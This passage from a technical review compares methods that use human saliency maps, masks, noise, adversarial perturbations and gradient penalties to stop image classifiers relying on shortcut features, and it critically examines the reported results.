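The formulas for all three solvers do not quite match the objective. The objective penalises the gradient's size, but the formulas measure how much the gradient changes between the clean and perturbed images. For a linear output au + bv, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the change is zero even if the network relies entirely on the patch. Adding the size of the clean gradient to the size of the change would fix this, since the sum is never smaller than the size of the perturbed gradient.

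Ghitu and colleagues checked whether R4 reduces sensitivity to masked pixels in particular by computing the range of gradients possible under small changes to the input. The table gives the average range for masked pixels divided by the average range for other pixels, so lower values are better. Decoy-DERM is a set of small skin images with artificial shortcuts.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | ISIC | Leaves |
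|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.497 | 0.851 | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.565 | 0.992 | 0.835 | 0.970 |
| Rand-R4 | 0.339 | 0.997 | 0.869 | 0.984 |
| Adv-R4 | 0.321 | 0.985 | 0.889 | 0.733 |
| Cert-R4 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.842 | 0.914 |

Cert-R4 has by far the lowest ratios on the synthetic datasets, but it has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of interval that the test measures. On the real photographs, most ratios are close to ERM's, so R4's higher accuracy there must have a cause that this measure does not capture. The gradient penalty has the lowest ratio on ISIC, but Ghitu and colleagues attribute this to a network that had become insensitive to both regions and learned little from either.

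### Matching a class activation map

Researchers in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from their faces or eyes, usually train the network's saliency to match the whole human map. Most of them use the *class activation map* (CAM) instead of pixel gradients. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps F₁, …, F_N, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at each position of a coarse grid. The network averages each feature map over the grid and multiplies the average by a weight for each class. For class c, the activation map is

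$$s^{(c)}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j^{(c)}F_j ,$$

and its average over the grid is the score of class c, apart from a constant. The map therefore splits the score into contributions from different positions.

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, add a comparison of this map with the human one to the classification loss:

$$\gamma\,\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+(1-\gamma)\,\big\|h-s\big\|^2 .$$

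Here h is the human map, reduced to the size of the grid, s is the activation map, and γ is 0.5. Both maps are rescaled to between 0 and 1. Later versions use the mean squared error, which differs only in dividing the squared distance by the number of grid cells.

In a skin classifier with a two-by-two grid, the patch might contribute 4 to the benign score in the top left cell and the lesion 1 in the bottom right. The score is the average over the four cells, 1.25. Rescaling turns the values into 1 and 0.25, with zeros elsewhere. If the human map has a 1 on the lesion and zeros elsewhere, the mean squared error is (1² + 0.75²)/4 = 0.39. Setting the weight of the patch feature to zero leaves only the lesion's contribution, which rescales to 1, and the error falls to zero.

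The activation map requires only a forward pass, so this loss avoids the second differentiation that the gradient penalty needs. Boyd and colleagues chose the activation map over newer kinds of saliency map for that reason. But the map shows only roughly what the network uses. A cell deep in the network combines information from a large part of the image, so a high value over the lesion may still depend on a patch beside it. Rescaling also discards the absolute level. If the lesion's cell contributes 10.1 and every other cell contributes 10, the rescaled map matches the human one perfectly, although nearly all of the score comes from contributions that are the same everywhere.

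In the original experiment, Boyd and colleagues showed 363 online workers pairs of face images, one real and one synthetic, and asked them to say which was which and to highlight the regions that supported their answer. They kept only the highlights from correct answers, which gave 1,821 annotated images. The workers were right 69.2 per cent of the time. If they recognised the fake in some pairs and guessed in the rest, about 45 per cent of the correct answers were guesses, so many of the highlights may have had little to do with real clues.

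Despite this, the maps helped. The test used faces from six image generators, only one of which, StyleGAN2, had also produced some of the synthetic training faces. The next table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random synthetic face gets a higher "synthetic" score than a random real one, averaged over the six generators. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Network | Labels only | Labels only, seven times the data | Human maps |
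|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Inception v3 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Xception | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Human maps gave better results on average than seven times as many training images. But the extra images came from the same sources as the original ones and made Xception much worse, so the comparison doesn't show how well more varied images would have worked. Masks from an automatic face segmenter did worse than the human maps. The face test shows that human maps can help a network recognise new kinds of fakes, but it has no known shortcut, so it doesn't directly test whether the maps can make a network ignore a marked region.

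*Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) extends the method to iris photographs and chest X-rays. Networks trained without human maps needed from 2.4 times (irises) to 6.1 times (X-rays) as much data to match networks trained with them. The loss has two parts, and the best weight γ for the classification part ranged from 0.25 to 0.85 when tuned to each network and task.

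In the recent iris test by Dowling and colleagues, gaze maps helped on average and drawn maps did not, but the results depended heavily on the type of fake. With gaze maps from a viewer's first impression, cleaned of stray fixations, the network accepted 19.2 per cent of printed irises, down from 55.4 per cent. But it accepted 39.4 per cent of printouts of eyes with patterned contact lenses, up from 23.4 per cent. Gaze maps are more diffuse than drawn maps, but this does not fully explain the difference in results, because blurring the drawn maps to the same spread did not close the gap. The best gaze maps reduced the original error by 10.6 points on average, while classifiers built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, reduced it by at most 1.1 points.

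### The difference between two classes' maps

A network with two classes chooses the one with the higher score, so its decision depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding the same pattern to both activation maps raises both scores equally and leaves the decision unchanged. The activation map for the correct class can therefore match the human map while the decision depends on something else.

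Piland and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks to place the correct class's activation map along the edges of the image, which earlier work had shown need not reduce accuracy. They then subtracted the wrong class's map from the correct class's map. In examples from chest X-rays and synthetic faces, the difference highlighted the chest or the area around the eyes instead of the edges. These selected examples don't measure the effect, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

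Piland and colleagues turned this into a training method that compares the human map with the difference,

$$d=\mathrm{rescale}\big(s^{(\text{correct})}-s^{(\text{wrong})}\big),$$

where "rescale" means stretching the values to run from 0 to 1. They also tried two methods that treat the maps separately. Both match the correct class's map to the human one. The per-class method matches the wrong class's map to the inverse of the human map, while the contrast method matches it to the inverse of the correct class's own map, which lets the network depart from the human map where that helps.

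| Method, AUC | Chest X-rays | Irises | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class's map only | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.602 ± 0.029 |
| Difference | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.770 ± 0.097 | 0.651 ± 0.041 |
| Per-class | 0.856 ± 0.003 | 0.752 ± 0.103 | 0.651 ± 0.023 |
| Contrast | 0.855 ± 0.002 | 0.790 ± 0.089 | 0.609 ± 0.029 |

The difference map raised the AUC on faces by 0.049. If the spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs, this gain has a standard error of about 0.016 and is unlikely to be due to chance. On X-rays, all three new methods did slightly worse than the old one, and on irises the spread is too large to rank them.

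Even the gain on faces may not be an advance. Piland and colleagues used the same images and the same type of network as Boyd and colleagues, whose DenseNet-121 had an average AUC of 0.65 with the original method. When Piland and colleagues reimplemented that method, it scored only 0.602, so their new methods only recovered the earlier result. Differences in training settings could explain the lower score.

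### Training on labels and maps in turn

The losses described so far add an accuracy term to a saliency term. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that this is a mistake because the two terms may pull the parameters in opposite directions and leave the network stuck. But opposing gradients don't necessarily indicate a problem, since they also cancel at the best compromise between any two goals. The paper's more serious objection is that many saliency maps describe a network's behaviour poorly, so training them to look right may not change what the network uses.

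Their alternative switches between two steps. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second blanks out everything outside the region an expert marked and uses the convolutional layers to compute features from the result. It then adjusts one additional layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region. The second step changes no other part of the network, so it can't undo what the convolutional layers learned from the labels.

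They tested whether networks had learned the intended rule by changing the shapes while keeping the rule. For example, networks that had learned to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round ones had to classify plain triangles and circles. After training on 50 images from each version of the data with equal classes, accuracy was 77.2 per cent with the two-step method, 61.6 with the gradient penalty and 58.7 with labels alone. The gradient penalty beat labels alone in only five of 13 combinations of task, sample size and class balance. Most of these tests measured learning from little data rather than resistance to a strong shortcut, so they are stronger evidence against the penalty as a general aid to training than as a remedy for shortcuts like the ISIC patch.

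### Joining attacks with saliency constraints

In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a network on attacked images while also constraining its saliency. They argue that a network trained only to match a saliency map may change both its answer and its saliency after a tiny perturbation, and that adversarial training alone may produce a network that consistently relies on the wrong region.

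Their saliency map is Grad-CAM, a variant of the class activation map that works with more types of network. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class's output with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. Because the weights are gradients, training on Grad-CAM requires the second differentiation that ordinary class activation maps avoid.

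The loss has four parts. The classification loss applies to the clean image. For the attack part, a gradient search finds a perturbation of the whole image that raises the loss, and the network is penalised for any change in its predicted probabilities or its saliency:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\varepsilon^{*})\big)+\lambda_4\,\big\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\varepsilon^{*})\big\|_2 .$$

Here ε* is the perturbation found by the search, Φ is the saliency map, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The alignment part compares Φ(x) with a reference map. The last part blends pairs of images from the same class and requires the right label and a saliency map blended in the same way. It also favours maps that highlight only a small area. In the main experiments, the search takes ten steps and can change each pixel by up to 0.02.

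To save annotation, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the photograph as the reference map instead of a human-made one, treating brightness as a stand-in for relevance. This may work when the object is brighter than its surroundings, but the object could just as well be darker. A dark mole on pale skin would get low values, so the alignment term would direct the network towards the skin around it. The loss does not require the grey image, so a human map could replace it.

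They also prove a limit on how far the output can change when the background changes and the object stays the same. The limit is the size of the gradient in the background times the distance moved, plus a term that grows with the square of that distance and with how quickly the gradient can vary. Heo and colleagues and Ghitu and colleagues raised the same concern about slopes between training images. However, the proof treats saliency as the pixel gradient, while the training method uses Grad-CAM, and keeping Grad-CAM stable does not guarantee a small pixel gradient. The proof also does not show that the training reduces either term. The attacks make much smaller changes than a new background would, and they may alter the object as well as its surroundings. Restricting the attacks to the irrelevant region and allowing much larger changes there would match the masked objective more closely.

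## The methods compared on the same data

Heo and colleagues compared masked noise with attacks, interval bounds and gradient penalties by training a network with each method on the same images and masks. They measured worst-group accuracy on three datasets.

In their Decoy-MNIST, one half of each image shows a handwritten digit and the other half shows a block whose colour identifies that digit. The two halves swap places at random, so a network can't avoid the block by ignoring one side. In the validation and test images, the block instead has the colour of a different digit, chosen at random. The groups are the ten digits.

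The groups in the leaf data are its two classes, healthy leaves and leaves with the black spots of an infection. No photographs from outside the laboratory were available, so Heo and colleagues replaced every background pixel in the test images with a single average value. For ISIC they used ordinary test images and the three groups described earlier: benign with a patch, benign without one, and malignant.

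The digit network is fully connected, and the other two have four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with no pretraining. Heo and colleagues tuned the learning rate and optimiser for ERM and kept them for every method. They chose each method's own settings on validation images and trained with three random seeds. The gradient penalty had an advantage in tuning because they tried four values each for its strength and weight decay, but list only five values of σ for Avg-Ex.

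The validation images also helped on Decoy-MNIST. They already break the link between colour and digit, so they show which settings resist the shortcut. Someone whose images all contain the shortcut could not choose settings this way.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over the three runs.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Leaves | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
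| ERM | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 ± 1.4 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| Penalty of Rieger and colleagues | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 54.2 ± 24.7 | 60.9 ± 3.0 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 ± 2.0 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
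| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

Avg-Ex scores below PGD-Ex, IBP-Ex and the gradient penalty on all three datasets. The differences on Decoy-MNIST and the leaf data are mostly far larger than the spread across runs, but three runs are too few to settle the order on ISIC. On ISIC, PGD-Ex leads the gradient penalty by 4.2 points, with a standard error of about 4.9. Its 8.5-point lead over ERM is more certain, with a standard error of 2.8. Avg-Ex is 0.7 points behind ERM with a standard error of 4.0, so a true gain of several points over ERM can't be ruled out.

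### Where noise helps and where it doesn't

Noise raised worst-group accuracy on the leaves by almost ten points. This surprised Heo and colleagues, who suggest that the misleading background features are "spiky or unstable", so that simple perturbations destroy them. If the network identifies the nutrient solution from fine variations between neighbouring pixels, independent noise hides those variations, and the network has to rely on the leaf. Avg-Ex has a higher average accuracy than the gradient penalty, 76.3 per cent against 72.4, but the penalty has the higher worst-group accuracy because it performs more evenly across the two classes.

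The test also suits noise training. Filling the background with one value removes all fine variation, and Heo and colleagues acknowledge that any method that diverts the network from the background can do well on this test. In a second test, they instead added noise to the background at three strengths. At the weakest, the worst-group accuracy was 43.5 per cent for ERM, 66.1 for the gradient penalty and 67.2 for PGD-Ex with the penalty. At the strongest, the scores were 22.0, 34.8 and 50.8, respectively. They did not run this second test on Avg-Ex, which trains on the same kind of change.

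A patch in ISIC is a large area of similar colour, which remains visible under independent noise because the noise averages out over neighbouring pixels. The masks also confine the noise to benign images, because only those have patches. A noisy patch is therefore as reliable a sign of a benign image as a clean one, and a network can use both without raising either term of the loss. An attack is also confined to benign images, but it can search for colours that make the patch less recognisable, so the network has to use the lesion. In the other two datasets, images of every class receive noise, so the presence of noise does not indicate the label.

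Decoy-MNIST resembles the linear example with many perfect decoys, where Avg-Ex left almost all the weight on the decoys. The digit network takes 2,352 input values per image. If half of them are decoys and the true feature has a noise variance of 0.1, the linear example's formula puts 98 per cent of the weight on the decoys at σ = 2, the strongest noise Heo and colleagues tried. A real digit is a more complicated feature, but the measured gain of nine points is similarly small. In their conference slides, Heo and colleagues call this problem the "curse of dimensionality" and say it applies to attacks too.

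### What changed on the skin images

The worst-group scores on ISIC don't show the tradeoff between two kinds of error. All the methods in the table classify benign lesions with a patch almost perfectly, so their worst-group scores depend on the two groups without patches.

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Malignant | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Avg-Ex | 62.3 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
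| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 66.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |

PGD-Ex gains 9.5 points on benign lesions and loses 7.9 on malignant ones, so the mean rises by only 0.8. ERM classifies too many patch-free lesions as malignant, probably because it has learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. The other methods correct this imbalance, but most are hardly better than ERM at telling benign lesions from malignant ones. Moving ERM's decision threshold so that it predicts "malignant" less often might have produced a similar worst-group score. The combination of PGD-Ex and the gradient penalty has the best mean, 2.2 points above ERM's.

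Every method lowers accuracy on malignant lesions, which matters more to patients than the worst-group score reflects. Avg-Ex's worst-group accuracy of 55.2 is well below its average on either group, so different groups must have been the worst in different runs. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of 11.7 points on benign lesions without a patch and 16.7 on malignant ones, so one noise-trained network may miss many cancers while another raises many false alarms.

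### Why a penalty and an attack work better together

The largest gain in the comparison comes from adding the gradient penalty to PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex on Decoy-MNIST. Each method alone scores around 50 per cent, and each combination scores at least 95.

The size of the gradient in the decoy half and its ratio to the gradient in the digit half, both described earlier, help to explain this. Dividing the size by the ratio gives a rough idea of how strongly each network responded to the digit, about 0.009 for the penalty and 130 for IBP-Ex. The penalised network had become unresponsive to everything, while the IBP-Ex network had learned the digit but still depended somewhat on the colour.

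That remaining dependence can still decide the answer, because changing the block's colour changes more than a thousand input values together, and their small effects add up. The penalty acts directly on each pixel's gradient, so it can remove effects that are spread too thinly for the perturbation loss to eliminate. The perturbation loss requires correct answers at colours far from the training image, where the penalty has no direct effect. Heo and colleagues report that the combined network scores low on both measures, but don't give the values.

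Their tests of different settings support this account. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Decoy-MNIST for PGD-Ex at several perturbation budgets κ, without the penalty and with it at weight λ = 1.

| | κ = 0.0001 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ = 4 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.4 | 13.6 | 40.1 | 52.8 | 51.4 | 58.6 | 42.6 |
| λ = 1 | 40.1 | 30.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 86.3 |

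With a budget of 0.1 or less, PGD-Ex does no better than Avg-Ex, and adding the penalty raises its accuracy only to 30 or 40 per cent. High accuracy requires both a large budget and the penalty. The penalty's exact weight matters less, since at κ = 3 any λ from 0.1 to 1.5 gives at least 93 per cent, but at λ = 0.0001 accuracy drops to 57.2 per cent.

Other penalties also help PGD-Ex, even ones that score poorly alone. Rieger and colleagues' penalty scores 10.0 alone and 64.2 with PGD-Ex. A penalty on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, scores 17.6 alone and 62.1 with PGD-Ex. However, combining methods does not always improve the score. On a small vision transformer, adding a penalty on the attention map to PGD-Ex raised its score only from 37.4 to 39.4, with spreads of about three points. On the leaves, adding the gradient penalty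 lowered PGD-Ex's score from 78.5 to 76.7, although Heo and colleagues state that combined methods beat their constituents on every dataset.

The gradient penalty's score on Decoy-MNIST is less certain than its spread suggests. In the separate test of settings, six values of λ from 5 to 1,000 gave worst-group accuracies between 21.5 and 36.2, well below the 46.2 in the main comparison. Weight decay could explain the difference, because the main comparison tuned it as well as λ.

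There may also be a copying error. At λ = 10, the average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and both spreads are identical to the main comparison's figures for group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues that trains on the group with the highest loss. There is little reason to expect group DRO to do well here, because the decoy already gives a low training loss on all ten digits. Its reported 28.1 per cent is therefore doubtful, and the first table leaves it out.

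Heo and colleagues did not combine Avg-Ex with the gradient penalty. In the CoRM experiment on ImageNet, that combination had the highest core accuracy and RCS, but its effect on a shortcut as large as the one in Decoy-MNIST is unknown.

### Running time

Heo and colleagues measured training time on ISIC relative to ERM.

| Training method | Time relative to ERM |
|---|---|
| IBP-Ex | 2.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 2.3 |
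| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 3.5 |
| PGD-Ex | 4.9 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 7.0 |

By these figures, IBP-Ex takes a little under half as long as PGD-Ex, though the paper's text says it takes a tenth as long. IBP-Ex with the penalty is 1.4 times as fast as PGD-Ex, compared with the threefold speedup stated in the text. The text also says that the two methods use 2.5 times and two times less memory than PGD-Ex, respectively, but the table has no memory figures.

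They did not time Avg-Ex, but by the earlier count of passes it should take about twice as long as ERM with one draw per image. That would be less than half the time of PGD-Ex but almost the same as IBP-Ex, which was nine points better on ISIC and on the leaves and 28 points better on Decoy-MNIST. Noise therefore saves little computation on networks small enough for interval bounds. On larger networks, the alternatives are PGD-Ex and the gradient penalty. Longer attacks may not be worth the extra computation, since raising the number of steps from 7 to 25 made worst-group accuracy unstable on ISIC and hardly changed it on the leaves.

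The only experiment with a larger network also omits Avg-Ex. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on six classes from Salient ImageNet, which Singla and colleagues later expanded for their noise training. Heo and colleagues report RCS on a scale up to 100.

| Training method | RCS | Accuracy | Points lost with noise on spurious regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.9 | 96.4 | 8.9 |
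| Gradient penalty | 52.5 | 88.3 | 6.1 |
| PGD-Ex | 58.7 | 93.8 | 3.6 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 65.0 | 94.6 | 0.8 |

The combined method has the highest RCS and loses the least accuracy to noise. But the dataset has only around 600 images, and a quarter of them are for testing, so a single image changes accuracy by about two thirds of a percentage point. The table also gives no measure of spread. The test photographs were probably in the network's pretraining data too, because Salient ImageNet takes its images from ImageNet.

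### Results for the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4, which penalises the largest masked gradient in the region around each image, on the same kinds of data. Their comparison includes neither Avg-Ex nor PGD-Ex. The method they tested that is most similar to noise training is Rand-R4, which randomly perturbs the masked region but penalises the largest change in the gradient instead of averaging the loss. They also tested a smoothed gradient penalty, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations.

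| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | Leaves | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.39 ± 1.7 | 48.39 ± 0.0 | 52.53 ± 10.0 | 51.66 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.43 ± 5.9 | 68.32 ± 8.8 | 64.80 ± 20.6 | 63.00 ± 4.1 |
| Smoothed gradient penalty | 85.28 ± 1.9 | 70.78 ± 7.1 | 61.86 ± 24.5 | 64.59 ± 10.5 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.65 ± 4.2 | 67.47 ± 9.6 | 72.44 ± 21.2 | 69.62 ± 11.7 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 88.05 ± 1.9 | 70.13 ± 5.6 | 75.97 ± 5.1 | 70.91 ± 2.1 |
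| Rand-R4 | 88.92 ± 1.4 | 69.47 ± 0.4 | 66.45 ± 29.2 | 78.15 ± 4.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.51 ± 1.2 | 70.47 ± 1.3 | 79.20 ± 5.7 | 66.65 ± 1.9 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.70 ± 0.4 | 78.11 ± 4.9 | 82.25 ± 1.1 | 71.52 ± 9.2 |

Cert-R4, the version with guaranteed bounds, does best on three of the four datasets. On ISIC, Rand-R4 does best, beating Adv-R4, the gradient search, by 11.5 points. A search should find larger gradients than random draws, but ReLU networks provide little signal to guide it, while random draws can land in other linear pieces without guidance. This could explain the ISIC result, but not why the two methods score about the same on the synthetic datasets.

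The leaf figures for Rand-R4 need more care. Its average accuracy over the two classes is 67.23 ± 8.2, and its worst-group accuracy is 66.45 ± 29.2. In any single run, the worse class can't score higher than the average of the two. So if the worst group had been chosen separately in each run, a spread of 29 points would have required some runs far below the average, which would have pulled the mean well below 66.

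The figures make sense if Ghitu and colleagues averaged each class over the runs and then reported the lower average. If so, Rand-R4 must have favoured healthy leaves in some runs and infected ones in others. Heo and colleagues instead take the worst group in each run. By that measure, Rand-R4 would score at most about 53 per cent if there were three runs. The gradient penalty's results on Decoy-DERM, 68.44 ± 1.7 on average and 68.32 ± 8.8 for the worst group, have the same pattern. Where the spread in this table is large, some runs may therefore have had much lower worst-group accuracy than the figure reported.

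Ghitu and colleagues also used BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In training, every positive review began with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". In testing, one of the two words appeared at a random place in each review. For text, Rand-R4 replaces words on a list of spurious words with others from the same list. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.97 per cent, compared with 0.1 for ERM, 64.72 for the gradient penalty (with a spread of 19.7 points) and 83.02 for Adv-R4 (with a spread of 12.3 points).

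On six ImageNet classes, RCS was 48.48 for ERM, 51.56 for the gradient penalty, 62.43 for Rand-R4 and 68.51 for Adv-R4. The penalty lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.10 to 95.53 per cent and Rand-R4 to 98.21, while Adv-R4 left it unchanged. In the published version of their paper, Ghitu and colleagues say they left the interval methods out of the ResNet-18 and BERT experiments because these methods scale poorly to large networks.

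They also count the passes each method needs. Adv-R4 takes two forward and two backward passes for every step of its search, so a ten-step search takes 20 of each. Cert-R4 takes two of each in total, though according to an appendix, interval arithmetic can take up to four times as much computation as an ordinary pass. Rand-R4 and Avg-Ex can both evaluate their random draws in parallel.

### Why figures do not carry across papers

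On Decoy-MNIST, ERM has an average accuracy of 63.9 per cent in Ghitu and colleagues' experiment and 15.1 per cent in Heo and colleagues'. The two experiments use very different versions of the dataset. Ghitu and colleagues put a small grey patch in one corner of the image and use a network with a single hidden layer. Heo and colleagues enlarged the shortcut to half the image because earlier work had found all the methods equally good on the original version.

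The benefit of combining methods also depends on the size of the shortcut. Adding the gradient penalty to IBP-Ex raises worst-group accuracy by 47.4 points with the large decoy but by only 4.4 with the small patch, where each method already works well alone. Avg-Ex's poor score on Decoy-MNIST was also measured with the large decoy. Noise might do much better against a corner patch, which has far fewer pixels to average over, but neither paper reports this test.

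Results on the real photographs are more comparable between the two papers, though ISIC scores still differ by up to six points for the same method. Ghitu and colleagues used a smaller skin network, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Despite these differences, the four methods tested in both papers rank in the same order on both ISIC and the leaves. From worst to best, they are ERM, the gradient penalty, IBP-Ex, and IBP-Ex with the penalty.

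Even the ranking of methods can change with the network and the measure. Rieger and colleagues found that their own penalty beat the gradient penalty on ISIC when they used a pretrained VGG network and the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers detected with the share of cancer diagnoses that are correct. Heo and colleagues trained a network from scratch, measured worst-group accuracy, and found the two penalties practically level, at 60.9 and 60.2 per cent. Comparing a later method's score with the 55.2 per cent of Avg-Ex on ISIC therefore doesn't measure progress over noise. That would require training both methods on the same images with the same network.

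### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen and colleagues report that their method, which combines attacks on the whole image with constraints on saliency, raises adversarial accuracy by 37 per cent and training time by 16 per cent. They tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on two image datasets. VLCS has about 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object, drawn from four sources, and Terra Incognita has about 11,000 wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. They trained and tested on each source separately, with attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.02.

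They don't say which baseline the 37 per cent refers to, but averaging their results over the sources suggests an answer.

| Training method | VLCS, under attack | Terra Incognita, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| Input gradient penalty, no mask | 25.9 | 14.4 |
| DRE | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| Full method | 62.8 | 50.1 |
| Full method without the reference map | 64.0 | 52.3 |

DRE keeps a network's saliency consistent across different sources of data. On VLCS, the full method leads DRE and the gradient penalty by 36.9 percentage points. This matches the reported gain, which is therefore almost certainly in points, since the relative increase would be 142 per cent. On Terra Incognita, the lead over DRE is 28.4 points. The extra protection did not reduce accuracy on clean images much, if at all. The full method scored 87.2 per cent on VLCS and 84.2 on Terra Incognita, compared with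 85.2 and 84.4 for ERM.

The lead might be smaller against other baselines. None of the seven is the ordinary attack training of Mądry and colleagues, which had about 50 per cent accuracy under attack in the CIFAR-10 comparison where ERM had none. The closest version is in the last row of the table. It keeps the attacks but drops the term that aligns saliency with a reference map, and it does slightly better under attack than the full method. Removing the attack term instead reduces accuracy under attack on Terra Incognita to 21.5 per cent, so the robustness comes from training on attacks. Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of attack, but not AutoAttack.

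The 16 per cent increase in training time also lacks a named baseline. The baseline is unlikely to be ERM, because the method runs a ten-step search for each image. By the earlier count of passes, that search takes about ten times as long as an ordinary training step, so the comparison must be with another slow method.

Chen and colleagues also tested each network, without attacks, on sources it had not seen in training. Average accuracy over the 12 pairs of training and test sources in VLCS was 65.9 per cent for their method, 63.6 for the gradient penalty and 61.5 for ERM. For DRE and one other baseline, three of the 12 figures are identical to those for the same two sources with training and test swapped. This looks like a copying error, so those two averages are unreliable.

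The reference map in all these results is a greyscale copy of the photograph. Chen and colleagues replaced it with maps labelled by people for networks trained on one of the sources, and accuracy on the other three sources rose by 2.0, 6.4 and 10.2 points. They do not report these networks' accuracy under attack.

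## Missing, wrong and uninformative maps

Many images have no human saliency map, and some maps mark the wrong region, yet comparisons of training methods usually assume that every image has a correct map. A method can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to what its maps contain.

### Fewer masks

Ghitu and colleagues varied the number of masks on Decoy-MNIST and Decoy-DERM, where a small patch reveals the class. They present the results as graphs without exact scores. When they removed images and masks together, the gradient penalty lost a lot of worst-group accuracy, while Cert-R4, which bounds the masked gradient around each image, lost less than 10 per cent. When they kept every Decoy-MNIST image and removed only masks, the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex deteriorated quickly, Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 held up better, and Cert-R4 hardly changed until no masks were left. They conclude that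 masks on 20 per cent of the training images can be enough.

Weight decay complicates that conclusion. In an earlier attempt at the experiment that removed only masks, Ghitu and colleagues fixed weight decay at its tuned value and were surprised that every method using it scored about the same however many masks it had. They then reran the experiment, reducing weight decay in proportion to the number of masks. But changing the weight decay lowered the scores of most methods on Decoy-MNIST. They suspect that in many published methods weight decay suppresses the shortcut more than the masks do, or is at least indispensable. A method that does as well with 20 per cent of the masks as with all of them may therefore be making little use of any.

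Cert-R4 provides better evidence that the masks matter. It used no weight decay on Decoy-MNIST, and its accuracy collapsed without masks. But it was also the method most sensitive to network design, and adding or removing layers made its accuracy drop rapidly.

The linear example with D perfect decoys and one noisy true feature shows what missing masks do to Avg-Ex. Suppose that a random fraction r of the examples have masks. The others receive no noise, so r multiplies the noise variance in the formula for the decoys' share of the weight:

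$$b=\frac{(1+\alpha)D}{(1+\alpha)D+\alpha\,r\,P\sigma^2}.$$

In a linear model, masking a fifth of the examples is equivalent to masking all of them with a fifth of the noise variance, because the model applies the same weights to every example. Raising σ by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, compensates for the missing masks. A neural network can treat masked and unmasked images differently if something distinguishes them, as in ISIC, where only benign images with a patch have masks.

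In an experiment by Tao and Shokri, providing maps for a tenth of the training images gave about 30 per cent of the accuracy gain from providing them for every image. They trained networks on simple shapes, with nine images of one class for every image of the other, and tested whether the networks had learned the intended rule. Averaged over seven combinations of task and sample size, accuracy was 62.9 per cent with labels alone, 66.1 with maps for the rarer class only, and 73.5 with maps for every image.

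### Masks in the wrong place

The same linear example shows the effect of inaccurate masks. The next table gives the decoys' share of the weight for α = 1, σ = 1 and D = P = 10.

| Where the noise goes | Decoys' share |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (ERM) | 1.00 |
| All ten decoys | 0.67 |
| All ten decoys, in a fifth of the examples | 0.91 |
| Nine of the ten decoys | 1.00 |
| All ten decoys and the true feature | 0.92 |
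| A random half of the features, redrawn for each example | 0.93 |
| The true feature only | 1.00 |

Omitting a single decoy from the mask makes the mask useless, because the model can put all its weight on that decoy, which never receives noise. Extending the mask over the true feature also removes most of the benefit.

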